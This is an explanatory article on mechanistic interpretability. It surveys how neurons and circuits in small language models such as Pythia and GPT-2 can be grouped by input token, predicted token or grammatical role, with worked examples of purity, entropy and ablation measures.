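# How circuits in small language models group by token

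## Tokens, neurons and circuits, and what it means to group them

A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out, from a trained network's internal numbers, how it computes those probabilities. Even a small model has millions of these numbers, so much of the work is finding parts that belong together. In small models, the parts can often be grouped by token. Some matter mainly when the model reads "the", and others when the next token should be a closing bracket. How far this grouping goes depends on which kind of part is being grouped and on what "by token" means.

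### From token to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture as a series of additions to a vector at each position in the text. The vector starts as an embedding, which is the row for that position's token (the input token) in a table called the embedding matrix. The table has one row of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary. Each layer then adds the outputs of an attention block and a feed-forward block to the vector. The running total is the residual stream.

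Each attention block has several heads, which carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, with the weights adding up to one. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix and adds their weighted sum to the stream. In "She ate an apple", a head at "an" can bring in information about "ate", so after the first attention block the vector at "an" can reflect more than the word "an".

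The feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP (multilayer perceptron), handles each position separately. For a vector x from the residual stream it computes

MLP(x) = W_out φ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here W_in has one row for each neuron, and φ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately (ReLU, for instance, turns negative numbers into zero). W_out maps the result back to the width of the residual stream, and b_in and b_out are constant offsets. Some recent models, such as Llama, omit the offsets, and Ferrando and colleagues leave them out of their version of the formula.

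A neuron is one entry of φ(W_in x + b_in). With n_j for the activation of neuron j and w_j for the matching column of W_out, the formula becomes

MLP(x) = n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + … + b_out

A neuron's row of W_in determines which vectors activate it, and its column of W_out is a fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. A neuron whose input weights match a small set of input tokens is a token detector, while one whose output weights raise the probability of a particular next token is tied to that predicted token instead. Because φ acts on each entry separately, individual neurons are also more likely to be interpretable on their own than arbitrary directions in the residual stream, where no such function singles out the axes.

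After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each score is also a sum (setting aside a normalisation step), so we can calculate how much each head or neuron added to the score for "apple".

### Circuits, and the tools for finding them

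A circuit is a set of model parts and their connections that together produce a behaviour. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* calls the term "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined", but the standard examples are more definite. An induction circuit uses two attention heads to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The circuit for indirect object identification completes a sentence such as "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Ann".

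Attribution estimates how much a part of the model contributed to one prediction. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) calculate it by multiplying a neuron's activation by the rate at which the log-probability of the model's top prediction changes with that activation, then taking the absolute value. If the activation is 2 and each unit adds 0.3 to the log-probability, the attribution is 0.6, which is roughly how much the log-probability would fall if the activation were set to zero. Ablation sets the part's output to zero and reruns the model to measure the actual change. Attribution assumes a linear response, but networks often respond nonlinearly, so attribution is useful for choosing candidate parts and ablation for testing them.

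Researchers commonly measure how much a prediction changed with the KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution over next tokens is from another. If p is the original distribution and q is the distribution after ablation, the divergence is the sum over all tokens t of p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)). It is zero when the two distributions are the same. For example, if a model gives 0.9 to one word and 0.1 to another, and ablation changes both to 0.5, the divergence is 0.37 using natural logarithms. Shilov and colleagues measured the divergence in Llama-3.1-8B, a model far larger than most of those discussed below. On prompts ending in "an", removing six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, a very large change in the prediction. When they kept those six neurons, plus four that are active on a large share of all text, and removed every other neuron in the same six layers, the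 median was 0.053.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers use it because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. The training objective rewards copying the activations accurately, which, as Shilov and colleagues point out, differs from capturing the computation that produced them.

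### The small models

Much of the evidence comes from a handful of models. Pythia is a family of different sizes, all with the same kind of training text, a large public collection called the Pile. Two of its smallest members, Pythia-14M and Pythia-70M, have six layers each and differ mainly in width:

| Model | Parameters | Parameters outside the embedding tables | Width of residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
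| Pythia-14M | 14,067,712 | 1,189,888 | 128 |
| Pythia-70M | 70,426,624 | 18,915,328 | 512 |

More than nine tenths of Pythia-14M's parameters are in tables with an entry for each token, and everything the model does with context has to fit in the remaining 1.2 million.

GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model that has become a standard test object, has around 125 million parameters. For *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) trained much smaller models, with 1 to 33 million parameters and in some cases only one or two layers. The training text was children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. The last of the recurring models, another one trained on the Pile, has four layers and 67 million parameters. It comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, in which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used it to scale up a method that nobody had yet applied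 to a full language model.

Working at this scale saves compute, which matters because some methods must rerun or retrain parts of a model a great many times. Eldan and Li also found their small models substantially easier to interpret than larger ones, with neurons that typically fire on tokens sharing a clear role in the sentence. There is also some evidence that findings from small models apply to larger models. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) found groups of predictions in Pythia-14M and checked them in Pythia models of 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, where the groups were still more cohesive than random sets.

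However, small models may also make a token-level account look stronger than it is. Eldan and Li observe that models the size of GPT-2 small can rarely keep a text coherent beyond a few words, so they probably rely more on the nearest tokens than large models do.

### Four things one can group

Neurons are the obvious things to group. A group might contain all the neurons that fire on commas. Shilov and colleagues instead group neurons that repeatedly receive high attribution on the same prompts. Such a neuron community is a set of physical parts of the model, and one can ablate it.

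Other methods group occurrences of a token in context, for example the word "will" at one particular spot in one particular document. Gordon and colleagues sorted occurrences from a sample of 780,000 into 510 clusters. They measured similarity by susceptibility, which is how strongly each attention head responds, to first order, when an occurrence gets more weight in the training data. Because the clusters contain pieces of text, they are indirect evidence about the model's parts. A cluster suggests that the model handles its members alike, but it does not identify which neurons or heads are responsible.

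A third approach splits up the weight matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues write each matrix W as approximately a sum of subcomponents, U_1 V_1ᵀ + U_2 V_2ᵀ + …, where every U and V is a single vector. When W multiplies an input x, each subcomponent adds its U to the output, scaled by the dot product of V and x. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. The method also covers attention layers, where a subcomponent typically spans several heads, so subcomponents need not follow the architecture's divisions. Each subcomponent is linked to tokens through the positions where the model depends on it.

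Finally, one can trace a separate circuit for each prompt and then group the circuits. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) define a prompt's circuit as a directed graph whose nodes are model components and whose edges are the signals that make one component's attention depend on another. In GPT-2 small, the graphs for indirect object identification average about 85 nodes and 154 edges. The graphs cluster by prompt format. The order of the names matters most in GPT-2 small, while smaller differences in wording matter most in Pythia-160M.

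A finding about tokens, neurons or circuits does not directly apply to the other two. A neuron can belong to a well-defined group and still be part of dozens of prompt circuits, and two occurrences of "will" can be in different clusters even though most of the same neurons are active on both.

### What "token-driven" can mean

Suppose each word in "She ate an apple" is one token. After reading "an", the model has to predict "apple". Which other positions belong in a group with this one?

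| What the group shares | Another member | Read there | Predicted there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input token | "We waited an hour" | an | hour |
| Predicted token | "He peeled the apple" | the | apple |
| Role | "They cooked a fish" | a | fish |

The "an" before "apple" can be grouped with other positions in three ways. Grouping by input token puts it with every other "an", whatever follows. Grouping by predicted token puts it with every position where "apple" comes next, even if the word before is "the", "red" or "Adam's". Grouping by role could put it with the "a" in "They cooked a fish", because both articles introduce a thing to eat, although the two positions share neither an input token nor a predicted token. A paper could report any of these groups as a circuit sorted by token.

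A real group can be tied to one token on the input side and to a class of words on the output side. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues removed belong to a community that passed their causal tests on 20,339 prompts. Of those prompts, 99.7% ended in "an", so the group is almost pure by input token. But its neurons promote any word that begins with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", and without the community it is "crucial".

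Gordon and colleagues name their clusters after the token the model has to predict, but clusters and tokens don't match one to one. Asterisks that stand for multiplication fall into different clusters from asterisks that mark emphasis in formatted text, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. Other clusters consist of a single predicted token in a single use, such as the exponent 2 in code-like mathematics.

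In a fixed phrase such as "United States", the positions where "United" leads to "States" share an input token, a predicted token and a role, so grouping them together is not evidence that circuits group by one of these rather than another. Cases where the same token has different roles, or where different tokens have the same role, are more informative.

### Token purity and its chance level

Token purity measures how closely a group follows tokens. It is the share of the group's members that have the group's most common token. One has to state whether purity is for input or predicted tokens, since the "an" community would score 0.997 on input tokens and much less on predicted ones. The usual formula for a whole set of groups, as in the textbook section *Evaluation of clustering*, adds up the count of the most common label in each group and divides by the total number of items. In the section's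 worked example, 17 items fall into three groups whose most common labels have 5, 4 and 3 members, so purity is 12/17, or about 0.71.

Whether a purity of 0.71 is high depends on what a random grouping would score. If 12 of 20 occurrences are "the" and the other 8 are all different words, four random groups of five will contain three copies of "the" each on average, so purity averages 0.60. Small groups also raise purity, up to 1 when every item has its own group. For example, if a sample holds five occurrences each of four tokens, each token's share is only 0.25, but random groups of five average 0.46 because some token is nearly always overrepresented in a group that small.

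In ordinary English the most common word, "the", makes up about 7% of running text, so a large random group would have a purity of about 0.07, and a purity of 0.6 would be far above chance. The chance level is often higher in interpretability work, because code and mathematics repeat a few symbols many times and many groups are small. Coarser labels also raise it. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) computes purity for clusters of sparse-autoencoder features with only four labels (symbolic, alphabetic, numeric and mixed), so if most features are alphabetic, most clusters will look pure.

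The remedy is to report the chance level next to the score. To estimate it, one can shuffle the tokens among the groups, keeping the group sizes fixed, and compute purity again. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) does something similar for clusters from two older models, BERT and RoBERTa. Agreement with reference clusters ranged from 0.497 to 0.765, while random clusters scored about 0.28. A rough correction is (purity − chance)/(1 − chance), which is 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect one. A purity of 0.8 then becomes 0.50 in the sample dominated by "the" and 0.63 in the sample with four equally common tokens.

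Even a corrected purity measures only how far the members of a group share a token. If a method splits the asterisks into a multiplication group and a formatting group, both have purity 1, but we need the context to know which group an asterisk belongs to. A group with equal numbers of "will", "must", "should" and "would" has a purity of only 0.25, but it may still be a good group by role.

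## Neurons that respond to particular tokens

Single neurons are the simplest parts to sort by token. Those in the first layer are the easiest to explain because their input vector is still close to the embedding of the current token. In deeper layers, many heads and neurons have added to that vector, so a neuron's link to one token is usually weaker. Some neurons are strongly linked to the next token and hardly at all to the current one.

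### How a first-layer neuron becomes selective

When the first feed-forward block runs, the residual stream at a position holds the input token's embedding e plus whatever the first attention block has added, a. Most models rescale this sum before the neurons read it, and some also add a vector for the position. Leaving both aside, a neuron with input weights w and offset b has the activation

φ(w·e + w·a + b)

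The first term is a score for the token that is the same wherever the token appears, so we can calculate it for the whole vocabulary without running the model. The second term depends on the context. In a selective neuron, b is usually negative, and −b acts as a threshold. If φ is ReLU, the neuron is active only when these two terms add up to more than −b.

Suppose embeddings had just two entries, the neuron's weights were (2, 1) and its threshold was 3.5. Let the embedding of "dog" be (2, 1), that of "Dog" (1.9, 0.8), that of "dogs" (1.2, 0.8) and that of "table" (−0.2, 0.7). The token score for "dog" is then 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.0. Suppose also that attention adds 0.8 to the total when the preceding words are "walked the", and takes away 0.9 when the preceding word is "hot". The activations are:

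| Input token | Token score | No context | After "walked the" | After "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Dog | 4.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| dogs | 3.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| table | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron is always active on "dog" and "Dog", though context changes how strongly. It is never active on "table", which is too far below the threshold for context to matter. Only "dogs" is close enough to the threshold for the surrounding words to make a difference, so the neuron is active on it in "walked the dogs" but not in "hot dogs".

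"Dog" scores almost as high as "dog" because the two embeddings are similar, so a neuron that responds to one form of a word tends to respond to others. The formula also allows unrelated tokens to score high for the same neuron, and this happens with many neurons.

### A test for token detectors

In 2023 Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a strict test. They applied it to OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron is either at exactly zero or active. The researchers ran the models on more than 5 million tokens of Wikipedia, mathematics problems, online discussion and code, and recorded which input tokens activated each neuron in the first half of the network. A neuron counts as a token detector if it passes three steps:

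1. Between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
2. Some tokens activate it at least 95% of the times they appear. These are the tokens it covers.
3. The covered tokens together account for at least 95% of its activations.

The second step ensures that the neuron rarely misses its tokens, and the third that it rarely fires on anything else. For example, a text might contain "dog" 600 times, "Dog" 100 times and "dogs" 300 times. If the "dog" neuron fires on every "dog" and "Dog", which are its covered tokens, and on half of the "dogs", the covered tokens account for 700 of its 850 activations, or 82%, and it fails. If it fires on only a tenth of the "dogs", the share is 700 out of 730, or 96%, and it passes. The test therefore excludes neurons whose activation often depends on context, even when all their tokens are forms of one word.

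The largest model, OPT-66b, has 5,351 token detectors, and smaller models have fewer. These detectors are a small fraction of OPT-66b's neurons, since each layer has more than 35,000. In models below 13 billion parameters, the number of detectors per layer rises and then falls with depth, while larger models already have many in the first layer. No layer of OPT-66b detects more than about 1,500 different tokens, but together the layers detect over 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that earlier layers do not.

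Voita and colleagues explain the trend with model size by the number of neurons available. A large model has enough to reserve some for single words. Some layers of OPT-66b even had neurons to spare, with more than 70% never becoming active on over 20 million tokens of text. A small model may have few neurons that pass the test for token detectors, even if it depends heavily on the input token, if each neuron has to serve several purposes.

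One model, OPT-350m, doesn't fit the trend. It has no dead neurons, and its activations are not concentrated on a few tokens. It also applies normalisation after each block, whereas the other OPT models apply it before. This difference is a plausible cause, though the comparison includes only one such model.

Most detectors respond to variants of a single word. One neuron in layer 1 responds to "title" and "titles", with and without a capital or a preceding space, and each variant is a separate token. Another responds to four forms of "weather", and two neurons in layer 10 respond to forms of "he" and "school". The "he" group has eight tokens, including forms of "him" and "himself". It can have more than five because the first step's limit applies only to the tokens needed to reach 95% of activations, and the group also includes rarer forms. Token purity would understate how coherent such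 a group is, since it counts " he" and " He" as different tokens.

The researchers multiplied each neuron's output weights by the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary to see what the detectors write back to the residual stream. The "weather" neuron promotes "patterns" and "conditions", and the "title" neuron promotes "holder", all of which are likely next words. The tokens these neurons suppress most include their own triggers. For example, the "weather" neuron lowers the score of "weather". More than 80% of the detectors suppress the tokens that activate them.

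Voita and colleagues interpret this as the removal of information the model no longer needs. The residual stream has to end as a prediction of the next token, so information about the current token has to be removed at some point. A simpler explanation is that a word seldom follows itself, so lowering its score directly improves the prediction. The output weights are compatible with both explanations, and the study didn't ablate the detectors to see what depends on them.

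These counts are now of historical interest because the test relies on exact zeros. GPT-2, Pythia and many later models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, so their neurons rarely output exactly zero. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that don't need a sharp line between on and off. They have also studied whether the same neurons recur when a model is trained again.

### Token entropy

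One such measure is token entropy, which describes how widely a neuron's activation is spread over the vocabulary. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, define it in three steps. For each token d, they add up the neuron's activation h over all positions i where d is the input token, and divide by the number of tokens N in the whole text:

μ_d = (1/N) Σ h(i)

They then divide each μ_d by the sum over the vocabulary, which gives shares p_d that add up to one. The token entropy is

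H = −Σ p_d log p_d

A neuron that is active on only one token has an entropy of zero. If "dog" accounts for 80% of a neuron's total activation and "Dog" and "dogs" account for 10% each, the entropy is 0.64 using natural logarithms. If a thousand tokens account for equal shares, the entropy is 6.9.

N is the length of the whole text, not the number of times d occurs, so μ_d is not the average activation on d. A common token therefore gets a larger share than a rare one even if the neuron responds equally to both. A neuron with the same activation everywhere would have shares equal to the token frequencies, so it would look more selective than it is.

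The "neurons" in this study also differ from those in the rest of this section. They are single entries of the vector that each layer passes on, not units in a feed-forward block. The researchers compared standard 24-layer models with versions in which all but the last two layers keep only the 64 largest entries of that vector and set the others to zero. Average entropy varied with depth as follows:

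| Layers | Standard model | Top-64 model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | about 9.3–9.5 | 6–7 |
| 5 to 7 | sharp drop | 6–7 |
| Later layers | gradual rise to about 8–9 | 6–7 |
| Last two | about 8–9 | sharp rise (no limit on active entries) |

High entropy in the first layers is compatible with the OPT results, where detectors appear early, because the two studies measure different things. In a standard model, the vector in the first layers contains full information about the input token, but this information is spread over all the vector's entries, so no single entry corresponds to one word. The feed-forward neurons take that vector as input and can detect the word. The standard model's figures also need some caution, since entries of its vector can be negative and the formula only yields proper shares when the sums are positive.

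Limiting the number of active entries makes them more selective, and wider models, which have more entries to choose from, had even lower entropy. In one of the top-64 models, entry 894 responds to "work", at first only in the lower layers and later in training in nearly all of them. When Takahashi and colleagues raised its value in layer 22, a story that began "Once upon a time" turned to power plants and engines. However, at a width of 1,024, the limit raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 11.76 to 14.96 on held-out text.

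### Storing the required context in a tree

Entropy measures how narrow a neuron's set of tokens is, but not what else has to be in the text for the neuron to fire. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) introduces a tool that records both and applies it to every neuron of a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer. The model's activation function, SoLU, discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once, which makes individual neurons easier to interpret.

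The tool starts from passages that activate a neuron strongly. In each passage it finds the token with the highest activation, then removes as much of the preceding text as it can while keeping at least half of that activation. To measure the importance of each remaining context token, it replaces the token with a blank. If the activation drops from 10 to 2, the token's importance is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A second language model, DistilBERT, proposes substitutes for the important tokens, and the tool keeps the variants that still produce at least half of the activation.

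The results go into a tree. The first level holds the tokens on which the neuron fires, and each branch below them runs backwards through the preceding text, with a wildcard where any token will do. In a tree for the invented "dog" neuron, the branch for "dog" would end there, because no context is necessary. The branch for "dogs" would continue to a wildcard, which matches "the", and then to "walked". To predict whether the neuron fires at some position, one looks up the token there and compares the tokens before it with the branches below. If they match a branch to its end, the tree returns the activation stored there.

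Foote and colleagues built each tree from ten passages and tested it on ten others, counting a neuron as firing when it reached half of its maximum activation. For comparison they used a plain lookup table, which predicts that a neuron fires on every token that made it fire in the first ten passages, whatever the context. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, recall is the share of real firings that the method predicted, and F1 combines the two:

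| Layer | Tree, F1 | Lookup, F1 | Lookup, precision | Lookup, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

The lookup table's recall stays near 0.8 or above at every depth, so even in the last layer most firings are on tokens that had already made the neuron fire in the first ten passages. Its precision is only 0.45 in the first layer, which suggests that many neurons there are more like the "dogs" row of the example than the "dog" row. Precision falls by more than half with depth. Deeper neurons still have a recognisable set of tokens, but they fire less reliably on the tokens in that set.

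The passages were the 20 in the whole training set that activate each neuron most, so the scores apply only to strong activations. The trees are also less accurate for neurons in deeper layers, partly because ten passages don't show everything these neurons respond to.

An automatic comparison of trees found 60 pairs of neurons whose firing tokens and context tokens both overlapped by more than 90%. One pair, a neuron in layer 1 and another in layer 4, had identical trees. Another search found a neuron that fires on many unrelated tokens, but only when they are part of a sequence that has occurred before, so no list of tokens could describe it.

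### Which neurons recur when a model is retrained

A neuron that responds to "dog" in one model could be an accident of that training run. To check this, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models of each size that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other four. For each neuron, they averaged its highest correlations with the four other models. They then subtracted the same average calculated after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other models, and called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

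Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, about 1.3%, met that standard. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.16%. The cutoff is arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, but the neurons above it are distinctive. They typically have a large negative offset, which corresponds to a high threshold in the "dog" example, so they are inactive most of the time and occasionally activate strongly.

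To sort them into families, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each one labels every position in the text with yes or no, for instance according to whether the token contains a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation v the label y explains:

1 − [(1 − β) σ²(v | y = 0) + β σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

Here β is the share of positions with the label "yes" and σ² is the variance. The result is 1 if the label determines the activation completely and 0 if it is of no help. The main families were these:

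| Family | What the activation follows | By token? |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or part of a word | Yes, by input token |
| Previous-token | The token one position back | Yes, but not the input token |
| Position | The distance from the start of the text | No |
| Syntax | A grammatical feature, such as negation or the plural | By role |
| Semantic | A topic, a language or a type of document | Mostly by context |

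Unigram neurons are the most common family and are concentrated in the first two layers. This agrees with what Voita and colleagues found in OPT, so such neurons are not specific to OPT or to ReLU. Many unigram neurons have near-duplicates in the same model that react differently to variants of the token, for example to "an" as a separate word and "an" at the start of a longer one. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that these neurons extend the embedding table by storing details about each token that the embedding itself has no room for. A subgroup responds to initial letters. For 18 of the 26 letters, there is a universal neuron that is most active on the letter itself and also on tokens that begin with it.

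Previous-token neurons are most frequent in layers 4 to 6. One fires when the previous token contains a comma. These neurons depend on a token as strictly as unigram neurons do, but a test that checks only the input token would miss them. Syntax neurons occur at all depths. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a related case, a neuron that fires on "and", "but" and "also" in the middle of a clause but not at clause boundaries. Its firing therefore depends on both the word and its position in the sentence.

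Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of neurons that were universal grew from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and more than 80% of those that were universal at one checkpoint still were at the next. Setting the first layer's universal neurons to zero disturbed the predictions far more than zeroing those in any deeper layer. This may be because unigram neurons supply later layers with information about the input token, but this is an inference, since the study didn't separate unigram neurons from other universal neurons. Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons, about 95% of the total, made little difference. If so, most of the feed-forward computation would be dispensable, a surprising result that needs replication.

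### Neurons tied to the next token

A neuron can be described by the predictions it changes as well as by when it fires, and the two may involve different tokens. For example, neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large promotes the token " an" (the space is part of the token) before the model has read that word.

Given a prompt about picking an apple, GPT-2 Large predicts " an" with a probability of 64%. With "lemon" in place of "apple", it predicts " a". Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, shows how much of this difference depends on a single neuron. Copying only neuron 892's activation from the apple run into the lemon run restores 50% of the gap between the scores for " an" and " a". Copying the entire feed-forward block in the neuron's layer restores 49%, so the block's other neurons don't help restore the gap on this prompt.

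The neuron does the same on ordinary text. In a sample of about 10 million tokens from the Pile, the model's top prediction was " an" more often when the neuron's activation was higher, and always at the highest levels. This happens because the neuron's output weights have a far larger dot product with the embedding of " an" than any other neuron's do, so whenever the neuron fires, it adds something close to that embedding to the residual stream.

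The neuron's input tokens have no such pattern. It is most active on the word just before " an", and that word can be "picked" or almost anything else that an article can follow. Its token purity would be near one for predicted tokens and low for input tokens. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B are the reverse case, because they matter after the model has read "an" and promote words that begin with a vowel. Both could be described as neurons for "an", although they act at different positions and have different effects.

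Neurons that mainly raise or lower the scores of a particular set of tokens are common in the second half of GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues found them from the weights alone, by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix to get its effect on every token's score. Most neurons have small effects on many tokens. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a small set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years, and has almost no effect on most of the vocabulary. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of such a set. Prediction neurons become increasingly common after the halfway point, but suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers.

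To know what a neuron does, we need both its activations and its output weights. For example, a suppression neuron that lowers the scores of year tokens is more active when the next token is a year, so anyone who looked only at its activations would conclude that it predicts years. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it fires when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that it keeps the model from becoming overconfident.

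An output-side neuron can also promote more than one token. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 of GPT-2 Large promotes both " though" and " however", which have similar uses, so this case is closer to grouping by role than by token.

### Neurons for rare tokens

A neuron can also affect the prediction of a class of tokens that share only their frequency. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, looked for such neurons in the last feed-forward layer of several Pythia and GPT-2 models. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the prediction error on rare tokens changed. In Pythia-410M, 1.7% of the neurons had much more influence than the rest, some raising the probability of rare tokens and others lowering it.

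The evidence that these neurons form a unit is mixed. The paper's main text reports that they tend to be active together, with an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between their activations, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. But the correlations in its appendix are tiny, from 0.004 to 0.052, and in GPT-2 Large they are no higher than for random neurons.

In their follow-up, *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) found firmer evidence that rare-token neurons are coordinated. They counted how many independent directions it takes to capture 95% of the variation in a group's activations, then divided by the number of neurons in the group. The result was 0.72 to 0.81 for rare-token neurons and 0.82 to 0.90 for random ones, which suggests that rare-token neurons vary together, though only moderately. The study also found that common tokens have no comparable set of unusually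 influential neurons.

The follow-up then tested whether the neurons form separate modules. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so "scattered" here can't refer to physical distance. It refers to a network in which each pair of neurons has a link of strength A_ij, which is larger the more their activations have in common. An algorithm divides the network into groups and calculates the modularity

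Q = (1/2m) Σ (A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m), summed over pairs in the same group

where k_i is the total strength of neuron i's links and m is the total for the network. Q is high when links within groups are stronger than one would expect by chance. It was 0.27 to 0.39 for rare-token neurons and 0.15 to 0.19 for random ones. The difference was statistically significant only in Pythia-2.8B, and Liu and colleagues concluded that there are no modules. That is a generous reading of their own numbers, because Q was higher for the rare-token neurons in all five models.

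A second follow-up gives better evidence against modules. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, repeated the test with a version of Q that treats positive and negative correlations separately. In Pythia-410M, the rare-token groups scored 0.03 and 0.05, and the random groups scored 0.04. In GPT-2 XL, the rare-token groups scored 0.07 and 0.11, and the random groups scored 0.09. None of the differences was significant. The rare-token neurons probably don't form modules, but the question isn't settled because the result depends on how one measures the links.

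The evidence on attention is more consistent. Rare-token neurons appear to get their input from the same heads as every other neuron. If rare tokens had a separate pathway, a few heads should control these neurons. But when Liu switched off the most influential head in Pythia-410M, the neurons' activation fell by 7.8%, compared with 7.1% for a randomly chosen head and 42% for all the heads in a layer together. The results for GPT-2 XL were nearly the same. It thus appears that one can find rare-token neurons only by measuring their effect on the predictions, not by tracing a dedicated route through the model.

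## Why one neuron responds to several tokens

The "dog" neuron in the earlier example responded to forms of a single word, but many real neurons respond to tokens with no obvious connection. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes them as responding strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to humans.

There are two main explanations. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network has more features than neurons, so unrelated features have to share neurons. According to a newer proposal, recursive generalization, a neuron's triggers are related because it first learns to respond to one pattern during training and then to similar ones. If superposition is the right explanation, a neuron's list of tokens is partly arbitrary, and we have to look at combinations of neurons to find meaningful groups. If recursive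 generalization is right, we can sort each neuron individually by what its tokens have in common.

### How unrelated tokens can share neurons

Four neurons are enough to tell six word pairs apart if each pair activates two of them. An invented example:

| Word pair | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| prime factors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
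| magnetic field | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| high school | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| palm oil | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| second cousin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 fires on three unrelated token pairs. A neuron in the next layer can still detect "social security" by adding the activations of neurons 1 and 2 and applying a threshold of 1.5, since the sum is 2 for "social security" and at most 1 for the other token pairs. With 100 neurons, there would be 4,950 such two-neuron combinations.

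The scheme fails when two features are present at once. If "prime factors" and "palm oil" could occur at the same position, all four neurons would be active and the next layer would wrongly detect "social security". Word pairs avoid this problem because only one can end at each token.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported that some neurons in trained language models respond to several tokens. The study used probes, simple classifiers that predict whether a feature is present from a limited number of neurons. If one neuron is enough, the feature seems to have that neuron to itself. In early layers, neurons that fired on a pair such as "social security" also fired on many unrelated word sequences, and only a combination of several neurons singled out the pair. But in the middle layers, some features seemed to have dedicated neurons.

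A feature can be spread over several neurons even when there are enough neurons for every feature. For example, if neuron 1 computes f₁ + f₂ and neuron 2 computes f₁ − f₂, both respond to both features, yet half their sum is exactly f₁ and half their difference is f₂. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but not the reverse.

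*Sparse Transformer* (2026) takes a more direct approach by compressing a wide layer into a narrower one. The wide feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, only a few of which can be active at a time. It learned its features from natural language, whereas earlier tests used toy models whose features the experimenters had defined. An ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons was then trained to reproduce the wide layer's outputs, and it reached a normalised squared error of 0.078, where zero would be a perfect copy. A layer can therefore do nearly the same work with an eighth of the neurons, as the superposition hypothesis requires. This result does not show whether ordinary training leads to the same kind of compression.

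### Interference between tokens

Connections can be in superposition too. A model's residual stream has far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, so the model can't set the connection between every pair of tokens independently. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) measured the consequences in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream.

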